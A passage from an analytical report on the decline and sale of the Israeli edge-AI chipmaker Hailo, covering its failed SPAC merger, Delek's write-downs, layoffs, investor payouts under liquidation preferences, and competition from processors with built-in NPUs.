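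Hailo next tried to raise money through a special-purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a listed company with no business of its own. A SPAC's organizers sell shares to the public, usually at $10 each, put the cash in a trust account, and look for a private company to merge with. If the merger goes through, the private company's owners receive shares in the listed company, and the business gets whatever cash is left in the trust.

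SiliconANGLE's *Edge AI chip startup Hailo to go public via SPAC merger* (2026) notes that a SPAC merger is faster than an ordinary listing and avoids a roadshow, the series of meetings at which a company presents itself to large investors. Delek had also seen a SPAC merger work for Innoviz, another of its investments, which merged with one in 2021 at a valuation of $1.4 billion.

The weakness of a SPAC is that its shareholders can redeem their shares before the merger for about $10 apiece plus interest. They usually do so if the merged company's shares look likely to trade for less. If a SPAC has $100 million in its trust and the holders of 90% of the shares redeem, the company is left with $10 million before fees. That would have covered about two months of payroll for the 220 employees Hailo had in June, at the same assumed cost.

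For this reason, SPAC mergers often depend on outside investors who promise more cash. StoreDot, an Israeli battery developer, failed to complete its own SPAC merger in 2026 because it lacked such investors. According to CTech, StoreDot had to secure a minimum amount of cash, which institutions did not commit, and it expected many SPAC shareholders to redeem their shares.

Hailo signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding with a SPAC, almost certainly in March, as CTech reported. Globes dates it to April, but CTech found the memorandum in financial statements that Delek had published by the end of March. Neither newspaper named the SPAC or reported how much Hailo hoped to raise.

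The merger fell through on June 8, when Hailo announced that it was not making progress on the deal and had no other merger plans, according to Globes. Nobody has published the reason. StoreDot's experience suggests that cash was the problem, since both companies were trying to raise money in the same market in the same months, but there is no direct evidence of this for Hailo.

### Delek's accounts

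Delek owned 12.1% of Hailo, and its accounts are the best public record of Hailo's value in its last two years. Hailo was private and did not have to publish its finances, but Delek trades on the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange and has to report the value of its investments to shareholders.

At the end of 2024 Delek valued this stake at 412 million shekels, or $113 million at the exchange rate of the time (about 3.65 shekels to the dollar). That implies a value of about $930 million for all of Hailo, already well below $1.2 billion eight months after the last round. This may not mean that Delek had lost confidence. Investors in a late round often receive better rights than earlier ones, so an accountant may value the earlier shares at less.

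A year later Delek cut the value of the stake to NIS 170 million, or about $55 million, and recorded a loss of about $77 million. It based the new value on offers that Hailo had received from several SPACs, reduced by about 26%. CTech gives two reasons for the discount. The merger would take time, and Delek would have to keep its shares for a fixed period afterward (a lock-up). The value of the whole company follows from the size of the stake:

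$55 million ÷ 0.121 = $455 million

Undoing the discount gives the approximate value in the SPACs' offers:

$455 million ÷ 0.74 = $614 million

These calculations assume that the NIS 170 million covered only Delek's shares, that every Hailo share was worth the same, and that Delek took the full 26% off the SPACs' valuation.

Globes reported that the SPAC memorandum itself valued Hailo at less than $500 million, which is hard to reconcile with Delek's accounts. Delek's share of a $500 million company would be $60.5 million, or about $45 million after the discount, but Delek reported $55 million. The SPACs more likely offered around $600 million, and the figure below $500 million is that amount after Delek's discount.

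Hailo's value then seems to have fallen from $455 million at the end of 2025 to perhaps tens of millions of dollars in July 2026. But the two amounts aren't directly comparable, because a SPAC pays mostly in shares of the merged company, while Microchip had to pay cash. A high valuation costs a SPAC little cash and mainly determines how the old and new shareholders divide the company. CTech's reasons for Delek's discount also don't include the chance that the merger would fail, and when it did fail, the main basis for the valuation was gone.

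The value of Delek's investment rose once in 2026, from NIS 170 million at the end of December to NIS 197 million at the end of March. This was probably because Delek counted the $9 million loan as part of the investment, not because Hailo was doing better. At about 3.1 shekels to the dollar, the loan almost exactly matches the NIS 27 million increase.

| Date | Delek's figure | In dollars | Implied value of Hailo |
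| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | NIS 412 million | About $113 million | About $930 million |
| End of 2025 | NIS 170 million | About $55 million | About $455 million |
| End of March 2026 | NIS 197 million, probably including the loan | About $64 million | Not comparable |
| June 8, 2026 | Delek announces that it will write off most of this | | |

In August Delek took another Hailo-related write-off, of $54 million, according to a summary on CTech's *Delek* page. At 3.1 shekels to the dollar, that would leave about $10 million of the March figure, roughly what Hailo owed Delek on the loan. Delek may therefore have expected to recover its loan but almost nothing for its shares. This is a guess, because a small change in the exchange rate changes the remainder by several million dollars.

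The two write-offs come to $131 million, much more than Delek had paid. It had invested $34.5 million by June 2021. It probably invested more in 2024, because its stake stayed at about 12% even though Hailo issued new shares. Maintaining that stake would have cost around $15 million. Most of the $131 million was therefore paper gains Delek had recorded as Hailo's valuation rose, and its cash loss was closer to $50 million.

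### Half the staff and a search for a buyer

On the day the SPAC merger collapsed, Hailo announced that it would lay off about 110 people. CTech's *Former unicorn Hailo cuts 50% of workforce amid funding pressure* reported that the company had 220 employees before the cut. That is about 50 fewer than should have remained after the January layoffs, probably because either many employees had left on their own or the January figures were too high. TechTime's *Microchip to Acquire Hailo* says the workforce peaked at about 250, while CTech and Globes reported 300 or more in January.

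Hailo again presented the layoffs as a strategic choice. It said it had sold more than 500,000 chips and that its distributors could now do much of the work of its sales and support teams. The remaining staff would concentrate on robots and drones. The cut would save about $27 million a year at $250,000 per employee.

This time, Hailo openly connected the layoffs to a sale. It was considering "an acquisition or investment", and it described the smaller company as more flexible for potential buyers and investors. Schwiger found this unusually frank and compared the announcement to a pitch to buyers. The smaller payroll made Hailo cheaper to take over, but a buyer would get half as many engineers and support staff, and distributors would have to take over some of the work of helping customers convert their neural networks.

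Hailo was in a poor position to bargain. Any buyer could learn from Delek's accounts and the newspapers that Hailo was borrowing at 1.5% a month, that its SPAC merger had failed and that one of its largest shareholders was writing off most of its investment. A buyer that waited would probably get a lower price, as long as Hailo's engineers didn't leave first. One source told Globes in July that a chip company burning cash at this rate has to choose between raising more money, a sale and insolvency. By then Hailo had tried to raise money twice, through the private round it mentioned in January and through the SPAC.

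Globes, citing unnamed industry sources, reported that the Israeli Ministry of Defense had joined the rescue efforts. The ministry had a reason to care, since Hailo was selling to the defense sector and wanted to do more in drones. But Globes did not report that the ministry offered money, proposed a buyer or set conditions for a sale, so the ministry's influence on the outcome is unknown. Hailo's owners considered several ways to keep the business going before settling on a sale. Hailo and Microchip signed their agreement on July 24, less than seven weeks after the layoffs.

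### Who gets paid first

Hailo's investors may not have split the sale price in proportion to their shares. Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which give them the right to be paid before other shareholders when a company is sold. This right is called a liquidation preference. In the most common version, an investor who put in $10 million gets that $10 million back first, if there is enough money. Founders and employees usually have ordinary shares and receive only what is left.

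The preference has no effect if the sale goes well. An investor with 10% of a company that sells for $1.2 billion would rather convert to ordinary shares and take $120 million than ask for a smaller original investment back. The preference matters when the price is low. *Growth Equity Israel Update Spring 2023*, from the US investment bank Houlihan Lokey, discusses it as a possible floor under valuations after many companies had lost value. That floor holds only if the sale brings in enough to pay the investors who have the preference.

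In some companies, investors from all rounds rank equally and share any shortfall in proportion to what they invested. In others, the latest investors are paid first, often because they invested when nobody else would and could demand better terms. Hailo's terms are not public.

Lenders are paid before shareholders. For example, if Microchip paid $50 million and Hailo owed $12 million in loans, with no interest, fees or other debts, $38 million would remain for shareholders, who had invested $344 million.

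If all investors rank equally, each gets the same fraction back:

$38 million ÷ $344 million = 11 cents per dollar

If the investors who put in the last $120 million rank first, they take everything:

$38 million ÷ $120 million = 32 cents per dollar

The table adds a third case without preferences, in which all shareholders are paid in proportion to their stakes. It assumes that the last $120 million bought 10% of Hailo, based on a post-money valuation of $1.2 billion.

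| Ranking | Investors of the last $120 million | Investors of the earlier $224 million | Founders and employees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All investors equal | $13.3 million (11 cents per dollar) | $24.7 million (11 cents per dollar) | Nothing |
| Latest investors first | $38 million (32 cents per dollar) | Nothing | Nothing |
| No preferences | $3.8 million (3 cents per dollar) | A share of the remaining $34.2 million | A share of the remaining $34.2 million |

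The same investors could get back 3 cents or 32 cents per dollar, depending only on the contract. CTech's *Two Israeli startups raised half a billion dollars*, which blames such failures on boom-time valuations, suggests that late investors fare especially badly in sales like this. They do if there are no preferences, because they paid the most for each share, but if they rank first, they do better than everyone except the lenders. Some of Hailo's backers, including Agmon and the Zisapel family, invested both early and late, so a preference for the last round would have moved money from their old shares to their new ones.

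The price is also unknown. At $20 million, $8 million would remain after the loans were repaid, or about 2 cents per dollar invested if all investors ranked equally. At $100 million, they would get back 26 cents per dollar. If the last round ranked first, earlier investors would receive nothing unless the price exceeded $132 million. Microchip would have had to pay $356 million for all investors to recover what they had put in.

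## The explanation that customers came too slowly

The explanation most favorable to Hailo is that customers would have come if it could have afforded to wait longer. One source told Globes that Hailo's founders "built a product for a market that would eventually come" but were "ahead of their time". Others said that edge AI had spread to cameras, robots and factory machines more slowly than investors expected.

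Hailo had given a similar reason for its January layoffs. In June it went further and said it was abandoning areas where adoption had been slower than expected, as Globes reported. It did not name the areas either time.

The sources are unnamed and aren't neutral, because blaming a late market suits anyone who worked at Hailo or invested in it. Hailo's own statements also conflict with this explanation. On January 6, two days before the press reported its first layoffs, Hailo (2026) announced at the CES trade show that edge AI had "moved decisively into a mass-market reality".

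### From a first test to volume orders

Even so, the explanation has a real basis, because a device maker goes through several stages before it orders chips in large numbers. It first buys an evaluation board and tries its own neural network on the chip, which includes the conversion work described earlier. If the results are good, it builds a prototype. It may then decide to use the chip in a product, which is the design win. Most of the engineering comes afterward: the circuit board, the software, the heat tests and the safety certificates. The chipmaker gets large orders only when the finished product sells.

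This takes a long time in the car industry. The *2023 Annual Report* of iMotion, a Chinese company that makes computers for driver assistance, describes the steps. A carmaker may first pay for a proof of concept. It then sends a letter of nomination, which makes iMotion the supplier for a particular model, and iMotion starts integration, verification and testing. Car electronics also have to meet a safety standard with four levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, and the Hailo-8 supported ASIL B.

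iMotion began working with the Japanese chipmaker Renesas in 2020 and reported series production of a controller with Renesas's V4H chip in 2024. On the same four-year schedule, a car supplier that started with the Hailo-8 in 2021, when mass production began, would have needed it in volume in 2025. Nor does every nomination quickly become a product. iMotion's sales chief, Ulrich Lages, told the trade publication Driving Vision News that carmakers had nominated iMotion for about 100 projects, of which just over 50 were in production (DVN (2026) published the interview in January).

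Sales then start small. iMotion's mid-range controller brought in RMB 0.4 million in 2022 and RMB 14 million in 2023, its first year of bulk deliveries. In 2024 it brought in RMB 94 million, or about $13 million, according to iMotion's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2024*.

Factories can be even slower to adopt a new chip. A company with a working, certified machine has little reason to redesign it, so a new chipmaker often has to wait for the next model. Peddie notes that a design win in a factory or aircraft can last 10 to 20 years, but the chipmaker has to survive long enough to get one. At the $250,000 per employee per year assumed earlier, payroll for Hailo's 300 people during a two-year wait would have been $150 million, more than the company raised in its last round. Hailo could therefore have run out of money even with a good chip and willing customers.

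### 300 customers, 100 or dozens

In early 2024 Hailo said it had more than 300 customers. Evertiq's *AI chip specialist Hailo raises $120m* repeated the number and named Schneider Electric, Dell and ABB among them. (These names came before HP, although Peddie calls HP the first customer that Hailo disclosed.) In July 2026 Microchip counted more than 100 "current" customers, while Globes reported dozens.

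All three counts could be right if they measure different things. Hailo may have counted every company that had ever bought its chips, including those that bought a few for testing. But an announcement by Hailo that TechTime reprinted described the chips as "deployed" by more than 300 customers, and a company that has only tested a chip hasn't deployed it. Microchip's word "current" suggests that it counted only companies still buying the chips, and Globes may have meant those that bought significant quantities. Alternatively, Hailo may have lost most of its customers in two years.

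Globes said most of the customers were in East Asia, "especially in China", but none of the partners Hailo named at CES in January 2026 was Chinese. They included Fujitsu of Japan, ASUS of Taiwan and Husqvarna of Sweden. iMotion is the only Chinese customer with a detailed public record. Hailo's other Chinese customers either preferred not to be named or were too small to be worth naming.

Hailo's dependence on China was a risk because Chinese device makers could increasingly buy from Chinese chipmakers. iMotion told its shareholders that it had "rapidly improved its product lines based on domestic chips" in 2024.

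### Half a million chips

Hailo's figure of more than 500,000 chips sold is for its AI accelerators, according to CTech, so it probably excludes the Hailo-15. It covers about five years of mass production, an average of about 100,000 chips a year. It doesn't show whether sales were rising or falling, or how many chips ended up in finished products, since Hailo sold through distributors, which may hold stock. 500,000 chips would average 5,000 for each of Microchip's 100 current customers over Hailo's whole life.

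Hailo never published its revenue. Israel Innovation Authority's *hailo technologies ltd*, a government listing, puts the company at the "Revenue Growth" stage but has no amount. The following is therefore an illustration that uses two assumed average prices:

500,000 chips × $30 = $15 million

500,000 chips × $70 = $35 million

The range is plausible for the cheaper chips. Raspberry Pi launched its AI Kit, a board with a Hailo-8L, at $70, so Hailo must have received less than that for the chip. Industrial customers probably paid more for a Hailo-8. The calculation also leaves out the Hailo-15 and any fees for engineering work.

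Even $35 million would be only a tenth of what investors put in, and less than a fifth of the $190 million that Hailo had reportedly expected to earn in 2024. At $70 per chip, earning that much would have required selling 2.7 million chips that year.

Sales were far below plan, but that alone doesn't establish that the market developed late, because a company that loses orders to competitors would also have low sales. The sales figures for each route are more informative.

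### Cars

Hailo's best-documented design win was iMotion's iDC High, a controller for highway driving and automated parking. Hailo (2024) announced in January 2024 that iMotion had chosen the Hailo-8 to work beside Renesas's V4H, an SoC with its own NPU. A Chinese carmaker was to begin mass production in the second half of that year. Hailo and Renesas were already offering their chips together, in combinations starting at 60 TOPS, according to a release on PR Newswire. That is the sum of the V4H's 34 TOPS and the Hailo-8's 26.

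The controller seems to have reached production roughly on schedule, but probably without Hailo's chip. iMotion reported series production in 2024 of a controller called the iDC500. This is most likely the iDC High renamed, since iMotion also switched from a name to a number for its mid-range controller. Telematics Wire's *iMotion taps Renesas R-Car technology* (2025), a press release that doesn't mention Hailo, describes how iMotion's engineers rewrote their algorithms to fit the V4H's 34 TOPS, when competing systems needed at least 100.

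In his January 2026 interview, Lages said iMotion had reached mass production on the V4H with "only one SoC". He also listed chips from Horizon, Texas Instruments and Mobileye in iMotion's products, but none from Hailo. A Hailo-8 isn't an SoC, so his phrase doesn't strictly rule one out, and iMotion may have shipped some early controllers with both a V4H and a Hailo-8. But iMotion advertised 34 TOPS, and a controller with both chips would have had 60.

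If iMotion did drop the Hailo-8, Hailo lost that business because iMotion found a way to do without the second chip, not because adoption was slow. iMotion delivered 227,000 driver-assistance products in 2024, 75% more than the year before. From 2020 to 2024 it delivered 446,000, nearly as many units as Hailo's lifetime chip sales.

The early revenue would have been small in any case. In its review of 2024, iMotion singled out the growth of its cheaper controllers and gave no sales figure for the iDC500.

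Hailo also tried to reach Japanese carmakers. In 2024 it appointed NEXTY Electronics, a distributor in the Toyota Tsusho group, and the head of Hailo Japan called driver assistance "a key area of growth". Renesas's V4H did get into Toyota. TechInsights' *First Supply Win for Renesas R-Car V4H SoC* (2026) reports that it runs the safety controller of the new RAV4, launched in December 2025. (The "first" in the title is hard to square with iMotion's earlier production, unless it means the first win with a large global carmaker.)

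The RAV4 is weak evidence against Hailo. On a four-year schedule, Toyota's supplier would have chosen its chips around 2021, long before Hailo appointed NEXTY. The slow-customer explanation fits well here, because Hailo arrived too late for one generation of cars and couldn't afford to wait for the next.

Hailo's car demonstration at CES in January 2026 was a generative-AI assistant for the cabin. The company said it was working with global carmakers and their suppliers but named no car that would use its chips.

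### Security cameras

Hailo had two ways to enter the video security market. One was to sell the Hailo-8 as an add-on for recorders that store video from many cameras. Intel, whose processors run many of these recorders, promoted the combination in a joint brochure with Hailo. In it, Tom Larson, president of the equipment builder Velasea, says the Hailo-8 can cut hardware costs by up to 70% because the customer no longer needs a separate GPU server. Larson was selling the product, and the brochure has no sales figures.

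The other way was to put the Hailo-15 inside the camera. Hailo announced the chip in 2023, and at CES in January 2026 it showed cameras from Truen and Vicon that used it. Given the process described above, three years from announcement to finished cameras is about normal. CTech reported in June that Hailo had reorganized a few months earlier to speed up adoption of its camera products, so sales were probably behind plan.

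Cameras therefore support the slow-customer explanation better than cars do. Camera makers had chosen the chip and had products to show, but Hailo had little time left to benefit. Nobody has published how many of these cameras Truen and Vicon sold.

### Raspberry Pi boards

Hobbyists were Hailo's quickest customers because they don't need a safety certificate or a production line to use an add-on board for a Raspberry Pi. Raspberry Pi chose the Hailo-8L for its AI Kit in 2024 and later also sold boards with the Hailo-8. Hailo claimed in January 2026 that "tens of thousands of developers and makers" had endorsed the boards.

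Microchip cited more than 10,000 developers, and TechTime describes about 10,000 as monthly users. About 80% of them work with Raspberry Pi hardware, according to Peddie. That leaves perhaps 2,000 developing for other hardware, some of whom will have been students or colleagues on the same project.

A hobbyist usually buys one board. If Raspberry Pi had sold 50,000 boards with Hailo's chip and Hailo had received $30 for each chip, Hailo's revenue would have been $1.5 million, about a week of payroll when the company was at its largest. The sales figure and the chip price are both assumptions, but Hailo would have needed to sell millions of chips this way to support 300 employees.

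Its main value was as advertising. An engineer who tries a Hailo chip at home may later recommend it at work. Microchip calls this a "self-sustaining funnel" that turns developers into potential customers. But neither company has said how many developers became buyers, and two years is a short time for a hobby project to become a certified industrial product.

### PCs and shop terminals

ASUS announced the UGen300, a Hailo-10H-based USB accelerator for PCs, in the same week in January 2026 that Hailo announced its first layoffs. At CES that week, Hailo showed a Fujitsu checkout system that recognizes goods by camera. Fujitsu was the first company to bring HP's Hailo-10H module to market.

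The delay came from Hailo rather than from these customers. Hailo announced the Hailo-10 in April 2024, along with its $120 million round, but took more than a year to launch the Hailo-10H, the version these customers used. By then it had probably spent most of that money. TechTime dates the launch to July 2025, and Fujitsu and ASUS had products to show within about six months.

There are no public sales figures for either product. Both were so new when Hailo ran short of cash that even strong demand would barely have shown up in its accounts.

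### What forecasters expected

The Intel brochure includes a typical forecast from a 2021 Schneider Electric white paper. At that time, 5% of AI workloads ran at the edge and 95% in data centers. The split was expected to be even by 2028.

This was a bold prediction. For the ratio of edge to data-center work to rise from 5:95 to 50:50, edge AI has to grow 19 times as much as data-center AI. Over seven years that means outgrowing it by about 52% every year:

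19^(1/7) = 1.52

ChatGPT then set off an investment boom in data centers, which made the forecast much harder to meet. But edge AI could miss a 50% share and still grow as fast as Hailo had hoped, because the share also depends on data centers. It could also reach 50% without helping Hailo, if device makers ran it on other companies' chips.

Actual sales are a better test, and in cars they did not come late. iMotion estimated that about half of the new models in China in 2024 had level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, or a higher level. That is a share of models rather than of cars sold, but Chinese manufacturers sold 27.56 million passenger cars that year, so the number with such functions must have been in the millions. By January 2026, iMotion alone had delivered more than 100,000 systems for assisted highway driving.

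The evidence from Hailo's camera and robot customers consists of individual products, such as Husqvarna's latest robotic lawn mower, which uses AI vision to avoid animals and obstacles. Large volumes of robots still seem to have been some way off. Schwiger reported that in June 2026 Danon expected "tens of millions of IoT devices, drones, and robots" to appear "in the near future".

### The turn to physical AI

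Danon's forecast makes Hailo's last change of strategy look odd. In January Hailo said it was moving into robotics because adoption there was accelerating, but in June it called these markets "emerging". If slow adoption was the problem, an emerging market was unlikely to bring in money any sooner.

Hailo had reasons to pursue robot and drone makers, which were still choosing their suppliers, and defense customers, which often pay more per chip but order fewer. A low-power chip is also worth more in a machine that runs on a battery. But these customers test and certify parts too, so new design wins would have taken years to produce revenue. Hailo's existing customers in China would presumably have been little help in selling to Western armed forces.

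Hailo may have made the change partly to attract investors. It was trying to raise money when it announced the change, and in 2026 physical AI appealed to investors more than security cameras did.

### A late market or weak sales

The main objection is that other companies sold edge AI chips in volume during the same years. Mobileye (2026) reported revenue of $1.894 billion for 2025, up 15%. Newer designs sold too. S&P Global's *Desay expands intelligent driving solutions globally with NVIDIA partnership* reports that more than 20 carmakers adopted a driving computer with Nvidia chips that the Chinese supplier Desay launched in 2022. Globes itself partly blamed Hailo's crisis on "a significant increase in competition", which suggests that the market had customers.

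The comparison with Mobileye is somewhat unfair. Mobileye was founded in 1999 and had long relationships with carmakers, so its sales in 2025 came partly from decisions made before Hailo had a chip to offer. Even a large market can be closed to a newcomer until the next round of designs. Desay's computer is harder to discount for this reason, although Nvidia was not a newcomer either.

The explanation that customers came too slowly mostly fails for cars, Hailo's original target. It is more convincing for cameras and probably for robots. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish a market that developed late from weak sales.

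| Evidence | If the market was late | If Hailo's sales were weak | What is known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launches by customers that chose Hailo | Postponed, with Hailo's chip still in the design | On time, with another chip or none | iMotion launched, probably without Hailo |
| Other suppliers' sales for the same kind of device | Also low | High | High in cars |
| Hailo's bids for new designs | Often won, but with small first orders | Often lost | Not public |
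| Orders for existing designs in 2027 and 2028 | Rise without a new chip | Stay low or fall | Too early |

The most useful record would be a dated list of Hailo's design wins, with the number of chips each customer planned to buy and the number it bought. Microchip probably has such a list now but is unlikely to publish it. How long Microchip keeps the Hailo-8 and Hailo-15 in production, and whether it names new products that use them, may provide some indirect evidence of demand.

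## The explanation that a separate AI chip has little room

iMotion's driving computer probably reached production without the Hailo-8 because the Renesas chip inside it already had an NPU. The same thing may have happened in many other products. If so, edge AI could have become a large market on time and still left little room for Hailo, whose best-known chips only worked next to another company's processor.

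### Why a second chip is hard to sell

Every smart device needs a main processor, whether or not it runs a neural network. Suppliers now build NPUs into these processors, so device makers get one without buying a second chip. Adding an NPU costs the supplier much less than making a separate chip, because the NPU shares the package, memory and testing with the rest of the SoC.

A second chip also adds expenses beyond its price. It takes up board space and needs a link to the main processor, its own power circuits and a way to get rid of its heat. Engineers have to convert their networks with the accelerator company's compiler and write the rest of the software with the SoC supplier's tools. They then depend on two companies for software updates for as long as the product is on sale.

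A device maker would therefore buy a separate accelerator only if the built-in NPU is too weak for the job and an Nvidia Jetson module, which has its own main processor, costs too much or uses too much power.

How often that happens depends on the job. Qualcomm's QCS6490, an SoC with a 12 TOPS NPU, ran ResNet-50 at 238 frames per second in the test by Baltieri and Peruzzi. A camera that takes 30 frames a second needs about an eighth of that, so it would not benefit from the Hailo-8's higher speed. The object detector YOLOv5m needs about six times as much arithmetic per frame as ResNet-50, so at the same efficiency the Qualcomm chip would run it at about 40 frames per second. That is enough to run one such network on one camera's video, but not two. A recorder that runs even ResNet-50 on video from 16 cameras needs 480 frames per second, which is too much for the QCS6490 but not for the Hailo-8.

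The argument is therefore strong for a single camera and weaker for a recorder or a robot with several cameras.

### One camera built four ways

The table compares the parts of four smart camera designs. All four also need a lens, an image sensor and a network connection.

| | SoC with a built-in NPU | SoC without one, plus a Hailo-8 | Hailo-15 | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
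| Neural-network arithmetic | On the SoC | On a separate chip | On the Hailo-15 | On the module's GPU |
| Video compression | On the SoC | On the SoC | On the Hailo-15 | In software on the module's processor |
| Link between chips for video frames | None | Needed | None | None |
| Software tools | SoC supplier's | SoC supplier's and Hailo's | Hailo's | Nvidia's |
| Power | Whole camera typically under 4 W | About 2.5 W on top of the SoC | Similar to other camera SoCs | 12 to 13.5 W for the whole computer in tests |
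| Public price | None | $110 at launch for a Raspberry Pi board with the chip | None | $305 for the computer that Renney and colleagues tested |

Chipmakers negotiate prices with each large customer, so the public prices are rough guides. The $110 retail price includes a circuit board and a shop's margin, and a camera maker ordering 100,000 chips would pay much less per chip.

A Hailo-8 at its typical 2.5 watts would use more than 60% of the 4 watts that Hailo gives as the limit for a typical home or office camera. The smaller Hailo-8L would use nearly 40%. Even if these chips are efficient, a camera designer has to fit both their power use and the SoC's within that limit.

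### What a device maker would pay

A rough calculation gives the highest price at which a separate accelerator still makes sense:

highest price = saving on the SoC + redesign avoided − extra parts − integration work

The next table applies this to two products. It assumes that an SoC with a good NPU costs $15 more than one without, that the accelerator needs $3 of extra parts, and that fitting it into the product costs $500,000 in engineering. It also assumes that moving an existing product to a new SoC would cost $1 million, because the maker would have to redesign the board and rewrite and retest the software.

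| Per unit | New camera, 100,000 units | Existing factory machine, 5,000 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saving on the SoC | $15 | $15 |
| Redesign avoided | $0 | $200 |
| Extra parts | −$3 | −$3 |
| Integration work | −$5 | −$100 |
| Highest price for the accelerator | $7 | $112 |

The accelerator is worth only $7 in the new camera, and the accelerator company earns $700,000 from that product over its whole life. In the old machine it is worth $112, but the maker needs only 5,000 accelerators, so the company earns $560,000. At that rate, Hailo would have needed more than 100 new designs a year just to pay 300 employees.

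The amounts are assumptions. If no SoC in the right price range can do the job, the alternative is a Jetson, and the accelerator company can charge far more. Hailo's business depended on how many products were in that position.

### Competitors below and above

Hailo-8 accelerators compete with both built-in NPUs and Jetson modules. The table lists examples. The Jetson ratings come from *Physical AI custom chip startup SiMa.ai raises $150M at $1.45B valuation* (Dotson, 2026).

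| Chip or module | Stated TOPS | Typical use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NXP i.MX 95 | 2 | Industrial equipment and car displays |
| Rockchip RK3588 | 6 | Video recorders and small computers |
| Qualcomm QCS6490 | 12 | Cameras and handheld scanners |
| Renesas R-Car V4H | 34 | Driver assistance |
| Qualcomm Dragonwing IQ9 | Up to 100 | Robots and industrial computers |
| Nvidia Jetson T2000 | About 400 | Robot arms and large drones |
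| Nvidia Jetson T3000 | 865 | Robot arms and large drones |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor | 2,000 | Humanoid robots |

The ratings are not strictly comparable. For example, the AGX Thor's 2,000 TOPS is for 4-bit arithmetic, while the QCS6490's 12 TOPS is for 8-bit. Some suppliers also count multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Renesas rates its RZ/V2H industrial chip at 80 TOPS with these included and 8 TOPS without them.

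Even so, the Hailo-8's position has clearly worsened. When Hailo announced it in 2019, its 26 TOPS was far more than an ordinary embedded SoC offered. By 2026, the V4H and Qualcomm's larger chips had higher ratings and included the main processor. The newest laptops also had about as much AI computing power as the Hailo-10H by the time ASUS announced its plug-in Hailo accelerator, because Microsoft requires an NPU of at least 40 TOPS for computers with its Copilot+ label.

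In security cameras, Hailo's closest competitor was Ambarella, a US company that has shipped tens of millions of SoCs with AI circuits. Its CV7 family does the same jobs as the Hailo-15. Rockchip and Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon sell cheaper camera SoCs in China, where Hailo reportedly had many of its customers. US restrictions on Huawei gave Hailo some protection, because camera makers that sell to the US government generally avoid HiSilicon's parts.

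Nvidia's advantage is that engineers often develop a robot's neural networks on its GPUs and can move them to a Jetson with few changes. Dotson describes Nvidia's platform as dominant in physical AI but complex and power-hungry. Hailo and several other startups tried to offer simpler alternatives that use less power.

### Upgrades and Hailo's own SoC

A separate accelerator has some uses that this argument doesn't cover. Hailo sells the Hailo-8, Hailo-8L and Hailo-10H as M.2 modules, small cards that fit a standard slot in many industrial computers. A company that already makes a checkout terminal can add such a card without replacing the main board. It can also sell one model without AI and a more expensive one with it, using mostly the same parts.

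A separate accelerator with its own memory, such as the Hailo-10H, has another advantage for running language models. It adds to the device's total memory bandwidth, and the model doesn't take up memory that other software needs. An NPU inside an SoC normally has to share memory with the rest of the system.

These uses can support some sales, but the earlier calculation suggests why they might not support 300 employees. Upgrades are most valuable in machines that sell in small numbers, and each design may need its own engineering help. The accelerator's maker also loses the customer if the next version of the machine uses an SoC with a good enough NPU.

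The Hailo-15 is a bigger problem for the explanation. If Hailo failed because it sold the wrong kind of chip, its own SoC should have helped. One could reply that the Hailo-15 came too late and that most of Hailo's products were still accelerators, but that is an argument about timing and competition from Ambarella, not about separate chips. The lack of room for a second chip explains weak sales of the Hailo-8 much better than those of the Hailo-15.

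### Why NXP paid $307 million for Kinara

Kinara, a California company, also made separate NPUs for edge devices. On February 10, 2025, NXP, a Dutch chipmaker that sells processors for cars and industrial equipment, agreed to buy Kinara for $307 million in cash (NXP, 2025). NXP gave the same price, before closing adjustments, when it announced the closing on October 27 (NXP, 2025).

Kinara had raised $54 million in three rounds, according to Data Center Dynamics, and sold for 5.7 times that amount. Hailo had raised more than six times as much money as Kinara, but Kinara's price was 3 to 15 times the "tens of millions" that Globes reported for Hailo.

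NXP paid $307 million for Kinara, which made separate NPUs, even though NXP already built NPUs into its own processors. The deal seems to contradict the argument against separate chips, but NXP's built-in NPUs were small. They offered about 2 TOPS in the i.MX 8M Plus and the i.MX 95, too little for many of the generative models that NXP mentioned when it announced the deal. Buying Kinara let NXP offer customers much more AI computing power without waiting for a new generation of SoCs. NXP now advertises microcontrollers, applications processors and separate NPUs as a single range.

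NXP can also remove some of the drawbacks of a second chip by testing the two chips together, supplying software for both and giving the customer one place to call when something breaks. A separate NPU may therefore be worth more to a company that already sells the main processor than to an independent company. The Kinara deal supports this narrower version of the explanation.

The technology probably doesn't account for the whole difference in price. Kinara had no public crisis like Hailo's, so NXP had less reason to expect a bargain. Kinara also had enough cash, or enough support from its investors, to wait eight and a half months for the deal to close. Hailo, which signed after a failed merger and two rounds of layoffs, could hardly have waited that long. Its sale closed in 59 days.

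Timing also helped Kinara. NXP agreed to buy it in February 2025, when Delek still valued Hailo at about $930 million and Hailo had not yet launched the Hailo-10H. A buyer looking for a separate NPU that could run generative models would have found Kinara cheaper and further along. By the summer of 2026, when Hailo's owners would accept far less, NXP no longer had the same need for a separate NPU. Nobody has reported whether NXP ever considered buying Hailo, so this is only a plausible explanation.

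### What happened to similar companies

If the explanation is right, companies that sell separate accelerators should have done worse than those that sell SoCs. The table lists Hailo and six comparable startups.

| Company | Main product | Money raised | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kinara (US) | Separate NPUs | $54 million | Bought by NXP for $307 million in October 2025 |
| Untether AI (Canada) | Separate accelerators | More than $150 million | Closed in June 2025 |
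| Blaize (US) | Separate accelerators and complete systems | About $330 million before its listing | Listed on Nasdaq through a SPAC in January 2025 |
| Hailo (Israel) | Separate accelerators and a camera SoC | About $344 million | Bought by Microchip in September 2026, reportedly for tens of millions |
| Axelera (Netherlands) | Separate accelerators | More than $450 million, including grants and debt | Independent and in talks to raise $400 million in November 2026 |
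| SiMa.ai (US) | SoC | $500 million | Independent, valued at $1.45 billion in September 2026 |
| DeepX (South Korea) | Separate accelerators | At least $110 million | Independent, valued at $2.2 billion in August 2026 |

The companies' outcomes don't closely follow the type of chip they sold. Among those that mainly sold separate accelerators, Kinara made money for its investors, Untether closed, and Axelera and DeepX are still attracting capital. The sample is also small, and Untether sold to data centers as well as edge customers.

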